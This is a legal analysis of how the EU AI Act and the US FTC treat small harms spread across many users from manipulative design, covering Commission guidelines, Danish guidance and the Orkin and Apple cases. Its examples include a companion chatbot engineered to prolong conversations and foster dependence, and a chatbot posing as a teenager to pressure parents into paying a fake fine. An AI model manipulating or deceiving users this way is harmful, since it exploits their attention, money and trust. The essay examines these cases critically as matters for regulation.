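# Small harms to many people: how the law treats manipulative design that costs each user little

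## What diffuse harm is and why the law finds it hard to count

Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many people that each of them bears only a small part. Lawyers know it from price-fixing, where a cartel adds a few cents to each of millions of purchases. In digital products it tends to come from design, as when a company arranges a checkout page or a stream of notifications so that the typical user pays a little more, or stays a little longer, than they would have chosen to. Hardly anyone suffers much from such a design, but the aggregate harm, meaning the total across everyone affected, can be very large.

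Laws on manipulative and unfair design differ on whether the total harm across users matters. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that manipulate people into decisions that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can treat a business practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society from the platforms' design or use.

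Whether a law covers diffuse harm depends largely on whether it has a per-person threshold, a rule that applies only if at least one individual suffers harm beyond a set degree. If a loss of five euros is below that threshold, the law does not apply, whether one person loses that amount or ten million people each do.

### Money, time and attention

*Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, gives examples of small losses of money, time and attention. Surcharges of ten or twenty dollars appear late in a purchase, and White House economists estimate that ten kinds of these "junk fees" cost about $650 per household a year. One of the authors describes an airline refund that should have needed one click but took about an hour of phone menus and chat windows. Americans also receive nearly four billion scam and illegal marketing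 calls a month, roughly a dozen per resident, most of which take no more than a glance at the phone.

Official statistics already cover more than financial loss. The UK Government's *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024 additional analysis* defines detriment as a problem with a product that causes a consumer stress, costs them money or takes up their time. That definition leaves out lost attention, unless the interruption is bad enough to count as stress.

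Two terms describe how companies cause such harms. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, pressures or tricks users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a free trial that becomes a paid subscription, with the charge disclosed in a line of grey text. An engagement tactic is a feature or message meant to make users stay longer, return more often or spend more. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites Snapchat's "streaks", which count the consecutive days on which two friends have been in touch and so give both a reason to return the next day. The two categories overlap, and some writers extend "dark pattern" to any design that keeps people on an app longer than they intended. But an engagement tactic need not trick anybody, since an app can also keep its users by being good.

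### A worked example

A hypothetical AI companion, a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner, has 20 million users. To increase engagement, the company makes the chatbot respond to a user's goodnight with something that is hard to leave unanswered. If this holds each user for 5 extra minutes a week, it takes 260 minutes, or about 4.3 hours, per user each year, and about 87 million hours across all users. At an illustrative 10 euros an hour, each user loses about 43 euros a year and all of them together lose about 867 million euros.

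The estimated total depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is the price of an hour, since halving it halves the total. The second is that every extra minute is a loss. A user who enjoyed the longer conversation, and would choose it again knowing how the tactic works, has lost nothing, and it would be odd to charge the company for that time. Anyone who estimates the size of such harms has to decide what an hour is worth and which minutes count as losses.

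Even so, the example shows what a threshold does. If a law applied only where somebody loses at least 100 euros a year, the tactic would be lawful whether the company had 20 million users or two billion. If the law instead applied once total losses passed 100 million euros, it would cover the company at about 2.3 million users. The tactic and each user's experience of it are the same in both cases.

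### Three patterns behind one total

The figure of 867 million euros assumes that every user loses exactly 5 minutes. The same average could come from very different distributions of lost time, and people who argue about "small harms at scale" often have different distributions in mind.

In the simplest case, which is diffuse harm in the strict sense, small harms add up across people. Each user loses about 4.3 hours a year and nobody loses much more, so the harm is large only when all the users' losses are added together.

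Small harms to the same person can also accumulate over time. The lost time adds up to only about 43 hours over ten years of the tactic, but the worry is that repetition changes the person. A user who stays up a little later each week may come to rely on the chatbot and see less of other people, which is a different kind of harm from lost time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recognise that psychological harm may accumulate over time without being apparent at first. One of their examples is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it.

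Severe harm to a few is serious injury to a small share of users, and an average easily hides it. Suppose 99% of the companion's users lose nothing to the tactic, while the remaining 1% lose 500 minutes a week. The average is still 5 minutes a week and the total is still 87 million hours a year. But 200,000 people are each losing more than eight hours a week, or about 433 hours a year, so it would be wrong to call this a small harm to many.

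*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The figure counts people who show signs of risk, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. The paper presents it as a case in which each interaction is too slight to trigger a report but the interactions together affect a whole population. That seems right for single conversations, but it fits the people less well, because someone at risk of suicide faces a serious harm.

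Whether a harm meets a per-person legal threshold depends on which of the three patterns it follows. Severe harm to a few people can meet the threshold at once, if someone identifies them. Small harms that accumulate for the same person may meet it eventually. Harms that stay small for each person never meet it, however large the total across all users.

### Why victims rarely act

The main reason this matters is that people who suffer small harms usually do not look after themselves, often because they have not noticed the harm. A user of the companion app knows that her conversation ended at ten past eleven, but not that it would have ended at five past without the tactic, and she has no way to find out. The company may well know, if it compared users who received the message with users who did not.

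Data on fraud show a similar pattern. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed three FTC-sponsored surveys. Among people billed for something they hadn't agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone outside their family and friends. Among people who bought fraudulent credit card insurance or a fraudulent computer repair, fewer than 20% did. This may be because victims can see a strange charge on a bank statement but can't easily tell a useless repair from a real one.

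People who do notice may still decide that the loss isn't worth the trouble of complaining, which economists call rational apathy. Wardhaugh, in *Bogeymen, lunatics and fanatics*, quotes the American judge Richard Posner: "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Arons (2024), in *Mass Harm From a Law And Economics Perspective*, explains that victims may also wait to free-ride on another person's lawsuit, and as a result nobody may sue. Faure and Weber, in *Dispersed losses in tort law*, identify unequal information as another obstacle. It is a serious one in digital cases because the evidence is on the company's servers.

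Consumers give similar reasons. In the European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025), among people across the EU who had a problem with a purchase and did nothing about it, 57% thought that acting would take too long, 51% expected no satisfactory outcome and 45% thought the sums too small. Of those who did act, 85% went to the seller, while only 15% complained to a public authority and 5% went to court, so regulators see few of these problems even when consumers act on them.

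The share of victims who complain depends on the size of the loss. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, matched customer records from companies in nine American consumer protection cases with complaints about those companies in a national database. In the largest case, 12.3 million victims lost roughly $40 to $90 each and filed 4,271 complaints, about one for every 2,900 victims. In a case about a fraudulent business opportunity, 1,801 victims lost about $2,800 each and filed 259 complaints, about one for every seven victims. Multiplying victims by losses gives between $490 million and $1.1 billion for the first scheme and about $5 million for the second. Even on the lowest estimate, the first scheme did roughly a hundred times as much damage as the second, but it drew only about sixteen times as many complaints.

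Raval's selection of cases somewhat exaggerates that contrast. Raval included only cases with at least 150 complaints, so a scheme with 1,801 victims could enter the sample only if at least one victim in twelve had complained. This rule pushes up the complaint rates in the small cases, but it doesn't explain the very low rate in the big one. It also excludes the practices that almost nobody complained about, which are probably the ones closest to the companion app.

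Complaints also under-represent some victims more than others. After adjusting for the number of victims in each area, Raval found that the complaint rate fell by 61% as the share of black residents rose from none to all, and by 43% for Hispanic residents. An agency that picks its targets by counting complaints will tend to find frauds that take large sums from a few people and miss practices that cost millions of people a little each, especially where trust is low.

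Grouping claims helps because many claimants can share the cost of one lawsuit. However, *The preventive function of collective actions* warns that whoever leads the case may pursue their own interests instead of those of consumers. It also notes that under-enforcement persists if public authorities are absent or short of money. For a loss of 43 euros that consists entirely of late evenings, private claims seem unlikely to provide a remedy. Enforcement is then mostly left to public authorities, which can act only on the kinds of harm that their statutes name. Whether anyone ever examines the tactic may then depend on whether a provision covers harm to a person, to a group or to consumers in general.

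### Five questions to put to each law

The first question about any of these laws is whose harm counts: that of an identifiable user, a notional average consumer, a group or society. The ban in the AI Act, for instance, mentions harm to a "group of persons", which leaves open whether a group suffers significant harm when each member suffers a little.

The law nearly always counts lost money as harm, but it is less likely to count lost time and attention. Groundwork Collaborative complains that American legal remedies rarely put a value on the hours a company wastes. Scholars also disagree about which harms to count. The review *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) found that writers tend to recognise addiction as a harm of dark patterns in the United States, but much less so in the EU.

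The third question is whether the law adds the harm up, and the kind of harm can matter as much as the amount. Gomez and colleagues describe two rules on reporting incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets one threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and another at more than $1 billion in property damage. The property threshold is a total, but the companion app could waste $1 billion worth of users' time without meeting it, because lost time is not property damage. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, by contrast, include a threshold of 100,000 affected clients and require firms to combine related incidents that share a cause. Both rules govern reports to authorities and ban nothing, but they show that legislators can write a total into law.

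Some of the companion's users are lonely and glad of the extra five minutes, so a regulator may have to weigh their gain against other users' loss. The method of comparison can determine the result in advance. If an authority adds up the benefits across all 20 million users but considers the harms one person at a time, almost any popular product will pass.

Last, it matters who can bring a case and what they can seek. A public authority may be able to stop a practice or impose a fine without finding a victim willing to come forward. An individual who sues usually has to show a loss of their own, and one who can claim only the value of that loss has very little reason to sue over 43 euros.

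## The AI Act's ban on manipulation and its test of significant harm

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the AI practices that the EU bans, and the first two concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and both require significant harm. The Act does not define that term, so whether the bans can cover small harms spread across many people depends on how authorities and courts interpret it.

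The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices are the main official interpretation of the ban. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. Paragraph numbers below refer to the February text. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission acknowledges in paragraph 5 that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

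### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

According to the Commission, the ban applies only if four conditions all hold. Someone must place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. A plausible causal link must connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

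A subliminal technique works outside people's awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. The Commission's examples also include altering users' sense of time in a way that makes them impatient or dependent, which is closer to what an engagement tactic might do. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines people's free choice, typically by exploiting a cognitive bias or a psychological weakness. A technique can count as manipulative even if people notice its influence, as long as they can't resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information.

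Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation. A chatbot may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people who rate its answers during training unknowingly reward them. A company that trains a chatbot to prolong conversations could therefore meet this condition without designing any particular trick. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation, provided the company has taken precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

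Material distortion is an idea from EU consumer law. Under the AI Act, it means that a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and the Commission takes "appreciably" to mean substantially. Authorities would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, though they may look at particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. They do not have to prove that anyone's behaviour has changed, only that the technique is capable of changing it.

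This condition excludes many small harms before anyone has to measure them. If a design only slightly influences each user's choices, it doesn't substantially impair anyone's ability to decide, so the ban does not apply even if users lose a billion euros in total. A design that costs each person little can meet the condition only if the manipulation is strong, as in a convincing scam that takes twenty euros from each victim.

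The harm can fall on the person the system manipulates, another person or a "group of persons". The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but not lost time or attention. An hour of unwanted conversation would therefore have to count as psychological or economic harm, which is hard to argue if the user ends up neither poorer nor unwell.

The ban applies much more easily to severe harm to a few people than to small harms to many. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. If the provider can reasonably expect certain users to follow that advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even if most users are unharmed.

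### Vulnerable people and the missing group

Article 5(1)(b) protects children, older people, people with disabilities and people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It does not require the system to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, the Commission explains, these people already have less of that ability and cannot protect themselves as other adults might. The Commission also accepts that a harm may be significant for a child even if it would be less so for people in general. Loneliness alone does not bring someone within Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting a person's loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

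Article 5(1)(b) looks narrower on aggregate harm. It requires significant harm to "that person or another person" and does not mention groups. The obvious reading is that at least one person must suffer significant harm, so the threshold would apply per person.

In paragraph 120, the Commission treats harm to groups as relevant to both bans. It argues that Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, refers to such harm in connection with both, so authorities should interpret them consistently. It adds that authorities should consider harm to people whom the system does not affect directly, such as higher healthcare costs and lower productivity after AI systems have exploited children.

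The argument is not strong. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital can help explain a provision but cannot override its wording, and the legislators included groups in one ban but left them out of the next. The Commission's example of healthcare costs also starts from lasting damage to children's health, so it gives little support for adding up trivial harms. A regulator acting against diffuse harm would do better to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

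### How the Commission measures significance

The Commission explains significant harm in paragraphs 91 to 93, which are hard to reconcile with each other. Paragraph 91 says the term implies significant adverse impacts on the health or the financial and economic interests of "persons and groups of persons". Authorities are to decide case by case, but "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". If "individual effects" means effects on individuals, a loss of five euros each for ten million people can never qualify as significant harm.

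Several of the considerations listed in paragraph 92 concern quantity. Authorities should consider the cumulative effects of multiple actions and the extent of the harm. It is "also relevant" whether the harm affects a large number of people. Short-term and reversible effects may be less significant, "unless they occur frequently". The other considerations are severity, the vulnerability of the people affected and whether the harm is lasting. The Commission does not explain how to weigh these considerations, or whether very slight harm to each person can count as significant if a very large number of people are affected.

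In paragraph 93, the Commission adds that authorities should consider "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as immediate and direct harm. It gives bruises and temporary discomfort as examples of minor harm that does not reach the threshold, but says authorities should still assess the scale of the harm and any psychological or financial harm that comes with it. This leaves open whether minor harm can become significant when it affects many people, because it is unclear why authorities would need to assess scale if it never could.

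### Can scale replace severity?

These paragraphs allow two readings. On the replacement reading, a large number of victims can make up for the small size of each loss, so a group can suffer significant harm even if none of its members does. On the aggravation reading, Article 5(1)(a) requires significant harm to at least one person, and the number of victims can only make the case more serious.

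Paragraph 91 is the best evidence for the aggravation reading, given the natural meaning of "individual effects". It is possible, as a supporter of the replacement reading could argue, that the phrase instead means the particular effects in the case at hand, including effects on a group, since the sentence is about judging each case on its own facts.

The text of Article 5(1)(a) gives more support to the replacement reading. It refers to significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons". If a group could suffer significant harm only when one of its members did, "that person" and "another person" would already cover every case, and the mention of groups would be redundant. Courts usually try to avoid interpretations with that result.

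However, the Act may mention groups for a reason other than adding up small losses. The Commission gives the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. A deepfake can harm the person it depicts and also cause significant harm to people who share that person's ethnic origin or gender. These people are harmed because of a trait they have in common. The Act does not define a group, and it is unclear whether 20 million people who use the same app are one in this sense.

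The drafting history shows that legislators deliberately added the reference to groups. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered physical or psychological harm to "that person or another person". It did not refer to harm to a group or require the harm to be significant. By April 2023, a draft reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's overview, contained both "group of persons" and "significant harm". The legislators had widened the range of possible victims but raised the degree of harm required. This gives some support to the replacement reading, but nothing in the draft indicates that anyone meant small harms to be added together.

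The Act's rules on fines, however, are an argument for the aggravation reading. Under Article 99(7), an authority setting a fine must take into account, where appropriate, the number of people affected and the level of damage they suffered. The legislators thus knew how to make the number of people affected relevant, and they did so explicitly for the stage after an authority has found a breach. This does not prove that the number is irrelevant to whether there is a breach.

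Recital 29 extends the idea of significant harm to "harms that may be accumulated over time". The phrase most naturally covers harm that builds up for one person, such as growing dependence on an app, and it does not expressly allow authorities to add one person's loss to another's. The legislators also left accumulation in the preamble and did not include it in the April 2023 draft of Article 5(1)(a) or the final article, so the recital can guide how a court interprets significant harm but cannot create a separate ground for a ban.

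The Commission derives the considerations in paragraph 92 by analogy from other EU laws, and it cites two judgments on protected natural sites. *Waddenvereniging* (2004) concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, and *Sweetman* (2013) concerned an Irish road scheme that would have permanently destroyed about 1.5 hectares of limestone pavement. Both cases arose under the Habitats Directive, which requires authorities to assess any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, alone or in combination with other projects. Several projects that each do slight damage can therefore have a significant effect together.

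The analogy seems to support the replacement reading well, but it has limits. The law protects a nature site as a whole, whereas the users of an app are separate people, and the dispute is about whether the law should treat them as a whole. Under the Directive, a likely significant effect first leads to an assessment of the project, while under the AI Act significant harm is the last element needed for a ban and a fine. In *Sweetman*, the small area mattered because the loss was permanent and the habitat had priority protection, which fits the Commission's point about irreversible harm better than its point about the number of people.

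In paragraph 57, the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with the freedoms of others and attract the highest fines. Narrow interpretation favours the aggravation reading. A company can check whether its product is likely to injure or impoverish somebody, but it can't easily predict when a regulator will decide that many small losses add up to significant harm. The call for a "comprehensive approach" to protection in paragraph 93 supports a broader interpretation, but it is too general to outweigh the specific instruction in paragraph 57.

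The aggravation reading is stronger on the guidelines alone, mainly because of the sentence in paragraph 91. If a court started from the words of the Act instead, the replacement reading would have a reasonable chance, particularly for financial losses. Those losses are easy to add up, and a fraudster who takes twenty euros from each of a million people has done a great deal of damage. Lost time would be harder to bring within the ban on either reading.

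### Denmark's answer

At least one national authority, the Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), has adopted the replacement reading in its guidance on Article 5(1)(a), *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025). The agency supervises both manipulation bans in Denmark, so its view has practical weight, although, like the Commission's, it does not bind courts.

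The guidance gives an invented example in which a chatbot texts parents, posing as their teenage child. It claims to have received a penalty fare on a train, attaches a fake payment notice and presses for immediate payment with a stream of emotional messages. If one parent pays, the loss is too small to be significant, so the ban does not apply. If more than 100 parents pay, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen concludes that their losses together amount to significant financial harm, even though each parent's loss is still small.

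The example involves only 100 parents, which is surprisingly few. If each lost an illustrative 100 euros, they would lose 10,000 euros between them, so an authority that followed this example would need far fewer victims than the millions a popular app could have. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page summary of the ban says the harm must be serious either for the individual or because it affects many people. Its similar summary of Article 5(1)(b), *Forbudt brug af AI*, applies the same test to vulnerable people, even though that provision's wording on harm does not mention groups.

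The longer guidance also gives examples of how severity can fall as the number of victims rises.

| Kind of harm | One person | Several people | A large number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Serious injury, such as broken bones, or death | Moderate injuries, such as deep wounds | Minor injuries |
| Financial | Loss of a large share of their wealth, which they cannot recover unaided | Moderate losses that take some time to recover | Small losses that are inconvenient in everyday life |
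| Psychological | Need for lengthy psychiatric assessment or admission to hospital | Need for urgent psychiatric assessment | Need for psychological help, but not for medical assessment or admission |

Even in the last column, the harm to each person has to be noticeable. A small financial loss must cause inconvenience, which losing five euros may not do, and needing psychological help is a greater harm than losing an evening. On this approach, when more people are affected, each person needs to suffer less harm for the ban to apply, but some individual harm is still required. Most of the losses in the companion app example would still fall outside the ban because they are losses of time.

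Digitaliseringsstyrelsen relies on the Commission's sentence about the number of people affected, but its conclusion would be more persuasive if it also addressed the requirement in paragraph 91 that individual effects be significant. Its test for causation is also stricter than the Commission's. It requires proof that the person would very probably not have taken the decision without the AI system's influence, while the Commission requires only a plausible link. The difference matters little for a scam, because few parents would knowingly pay a stranger's fake penalty fare. It matters more for an engagement tactic, because a company's experiments might show that a message lengthens the average conversation without showing which users would otherwise have logged off.

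### Addictive design, companions and ordinary engagement

The Commission's concern with products that hold people's attention is how prolonged use affects their health and relationships. It warns that addictive design can cause anxiety and depression, which may lead to insomnia and other physical problems. One of its examples is a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and offers personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The possible results include lost sleep, poor concentration and worse performance at school.

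The Commission treats companion apps for adults similarly. In its example of an app that makes users emotionally dependent, the possible significant harms include suicidal behaviour. But it does not expect significant harm from an app whose humanlike design and responses to emotion only make it more appealing and engaging, unless the app also manipulates or deceives users in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. More time spent with a companion is therefore not a significant harm in itself.

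Children get more protection. The Commission warns that a system with humanlike emotional responses can manipulate how long children spend with it, foster unhealthy attachment and distort their understanding of real relationships. It still distinguishes exploitative design from legitimate efforts to increase engagement, which respect children's autonomy and safety and do not lead to significant harm. This distinction is partly circular, because a company cannot tell whether its tactic is legitimate until it knows whether the tactic causes significant harm.

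These examples involve harm that builds up over time or severe harm to a few people. None of the Commission's examples for the two bans depends on adding up small losses across many people. A tactic that takes a few minutes of each user's time would probably be lawful under Article 5 unless there was evidence that it was likely to lead to more serious harm, such as dependence. An authority with such evidence does not have to wait for that harm to occur, because the Commission says in paragraph 84 that the timing of the harm does not matter if it is reasonably likely.

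Manipulation that falls below the threshold can still breach other laws. The Commission points out that EU consumer law does not require significant harm, and that its test is whether a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's transactional decisions. The Digital Services Act also bans dark patterns in the interfaces of online platforms. The Commission regards such patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act, but only when they are likely to cause significant harm.

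### Fines, enforcement and the 2026 amendment

A company that breaches either ban faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. National market surveillance authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission notes that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, whether or not the practice has affected them. A consumer group can therefore complain about diffuse harm even when the victims do not.

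Enforcement of the bans started later than the bans did. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts the start at 2 August 2025 and describes supervision as highly fragmented. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU gives 2 August 2026 and says that member states had not finished naming their authorities. The two dates probably refer to different parts of the Act, since its penalty rules applied from August 2025 and its market surveillance chapter a year later.

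Because supervision is split among national authorities, they could disagree about whether small harms to many people add up to significant harm. A Danish authority following its own guidance could find that a practice breaches the Act while another country's authority considers it lawful. Under the Act's procedure for such disagreements, the Commission can decide whether a system with cross-border effects is a prohibited practice. The Court of Justice would still have final authority over what significant harm means.

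The EU amended Article 5 in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the two bans it added, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027. For manipulation, Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an overview from Latvia's central bank, still lists the 2025 guidelines.

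The new bans also work differently because legislators defined these practices by what the system produces, so an authority does not have to show how badly the material harmed anyone or how many people it harmed. According to William Fry, the bans apply to a provider if its system is intended to produce the prohibited material, or if the system's design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

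## The FTC's unfairness test, from Orkin to Apple and Amazon

Under American consumer law, many small losses can together be a substantial injury, a point the AI Act leaves open. The FTC has taken this view since 1980, and federal courts have accepted it. But the cases that established the rule are about money, and it is much less clear how the rule applies to lost time or attention.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove that anybody lost anything. Unfairness does require an injury. The FTC needs this charge when a design harms people but contains no false statement.

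### Section 5(n) and footnote 12

Under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The section refers to "consumers" in the plural and does not define "substantial" or require any one consumer to suffer much.

The unfairness test began as an FTC policy statement in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994, as Wright (2014) recounts in *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection*, a speech given while Wright was an FTC commissioner. The FTC wrote the statement, a letter to two senators, when its unfairness power was at risk. It had used that power so aggressively in the 1970s that Congress had suspended some of its rulemaking and was threatening to take the power away.

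In the letter, the FTC (1980) told the senators that it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". Footnote 12 to that sentence adds that an injury may still be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people", or if it creates a significant risk of concrete harm. The letter sets no minimum loss per person or number of people affected, so it is unclear whether a practice that wasted one second of time for each of a hundred million people would cause substantial injury.

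The letter is more restrictive about kinds of harm. Substantial injury is usually financial, and unwarranted risks to health or safety can also qualify, but "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, as when an advertisement merely offends some viewers. The FTC said such harm might count in extreme cases where someone can clearly show a tangible injury, and cited for comparison the federal law that bars debt collectors from harassing people with late-night telephone calls.

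Lost time does not appear in the letter. It is an awkward case because minutes are easy to count, but whether someone wasted them is very subjective.

The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid. The FTC normally expects people to protect themselves by shopping around, and it intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. For instance, one firm's servicemen took household furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The FTC accepted that people could in theory avoid almost any injury by having experts test every product or by suing for damages, but it thought these steps were often too expensive to be practical. When losses are small, a company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a lawsuit that nobody would sensibly bring.

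The FTC weighs a practice's benefits against its harms, and it also counts the burden a remedy would place on society through paperwork, restricted information and lost innovation. The letter does not explain how to compare a small harm to many people with a small benefit to many others. How to make that comparison became the main point of disagreement in the Apple case.

### Orkin's fee increases

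The leading case on small losses involves the pest control company Orkin. Between 1966 and 1975, Orkin sold "lifetime" termite guarantees that customers could renew each year for a fee stated in the contract, which was $18 in one contract and $37 in another. In 1968 it advertised that the fee "never increases", but in 1980 it raised the fees by 40% or to a minimum of $25, whichever was greater.

According to the federal appeals court's decision in *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (11th Cir. 1988), Orkin's president had written a memo on the pros and cons. The only advantage he listed was about $2.3 million in potential extra income, or roughly $10 for each of the 233,000 accounts. The drawbacks included complaints, lawsuits, and long-serving employees who might feel that the company was breaking its word.

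Orkin sent notices of the increase to about 207,000 customers. By August 1984 it had raised the fees of 142,902 of them, and it estimated the extra revenue through 1984 at $7,515,674. That is about $53 per customer over roughly four years, or $13 a year.

The FTC found the increases unfair and ordered Orkin to return to the contract prices. The court upheld the order, relying on the policy statement and agreeing with the FTC that an injury can be substantial even if each customer loses little in a year. It also called the level of injury "extraordinary", which makes sense only as a description of the total loss across all customers.

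Orkin argued that unhappy customers could avoid the increase, because the company had cancelled it for about 21,500 people. But Orkin told customers about this option only if they complained, so the FTC rejected the argument, and the court agreed. The decision fits what Raval found about complaints, since a remedy that depends on complaining will miss most of the people who lose small sums. The court also considered Orkin's reliance on its lawyers' advice irrelevant, because the Act exists to protect the public and the FTC does not have to show that a company meant any harm.

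The FTC had also counted losing the certainty of a fixed price as a harm. This intangible injury accompanied more than $7 million in overcharges, so we cannot tell whether it would have been enough alone.

*Orkin* was an easy case except for the small size of each customer's loss. The contracts fixed the price, and customers got no better service for the higher fee, so there was no benefit to weigh against the harm. An engagement tactic, by contrast, breaks no contract and may please some of the people it affects.

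### Neovi's cheques and Harvester's tractors

*FTC v. Neovi* made the footnote part of the law in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and seven other western states. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where people could create and send cheques. It did too little to make sure that users controlled the bank accounts they named, and fraudsters used it to write cheques on other people's accounts. In 2010 the court held that Neovi had acted unfairly, and repeated the FTC's formula that a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury.

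Neovi had issued roughly 150,000 cheques, worth more than $400 million, from accounts that it later froze for fraud. The average cheque was for over $2,500, so the court hardly needed the formula. More usefully for cases about small harms, the court said that victims whose banks repaid them had still suffered an injury, partly because getting the money back took time and trouble.

*International Harvester*, which the FTC decided in 1984, involved the opposite pattern. The company had made tractors whose hot fuel could spurt out of the tank when the driver loosened the cap. There were 12 injuries among 1.3 million tractors. The FTC still found substantial injury, because harm as severe as these burns can be enough even when few people suffer it.

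The American test therefore covers both diffuse harm and severe harm to a few, and diffuse harm doesn't have to meet a per-person threshold. *Orkin* would fail on the aggravation reading of the AI Act, which requires at least one person to suffer significant harm. It also shows how much a case about many small losses differs from one about a few large ones. The injury in *Orkin* rested entirely on the number of customers, whereas the number of tractors in *Harvester* was a reason for doubt.

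### Apple and the fifteen-minute window

Apple's in-app purchases raised both issues. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014), many games in Apple's App Store let children buy virtual goods for between 99 cents and $99.99 an item. When a parent typed in a password, Apple stored it for fifteen minutes, during which a child could keep buying things just by pressing a button. The password prompt did not disclose this, or even that entering the password approved a charge.

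Until March 2011, the window could open when a parent installed a game, even a free one. Apple then began asking for the password again at the first purchase inside the game, but entering it opened a new fifteen-minute window.

The design of some games made the problem worse. In Dragon Story, which Apple rated suitable for four-year-olds, a shop sold "gold" for real money alongside "coins" that players could get only with other play money. One parent complained of $534 in charges over two days. Another found that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel.

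Apple settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to get informed consent before charging people and to refund at least $32.5 million. Any of that sum left after a year would go to the FTC. The commissioners approved the settlement three to one, and the four of them wrote three statements. Ohlhausen, who voted for it, later described the statements as the most comprehensive discussion of unfairness by the commissioners since *International Harvester*.

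In *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, Ramirez and Brill (2014) considered the total harm to Apple's customers. Some had lost hundreds of dollars each, and thousands had lost smaller amounts that added up to large sums. At least tens of thousands had complained, and many others probably had not, because the charge was small or because Apple's stated policy was that all sales were final.

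Joshua Wright, the dissenting commissioner, agreed that a small harm to many people could be substantial, but thought the FTC had to put the number of complaints in context. Apple had recently announced its 50 billionth app download. Wright calculated that even 200,000 complaints would be only four per million downloads.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Fifty billion downloads is about seven for every person then alive, and most of them probably had nothing to do with children's games. The number of complaints also doesn't measure the number of victims. Wright also compared the harm with Apple's sales over five years. To be generous, he multiplied the $32.5 million settlement by ten. The assumed harm of $325 million was about 0.06% of Apple's total sales, 0.08% of its sales of phones, tablets and music players, and 4.6% of App Store sales.

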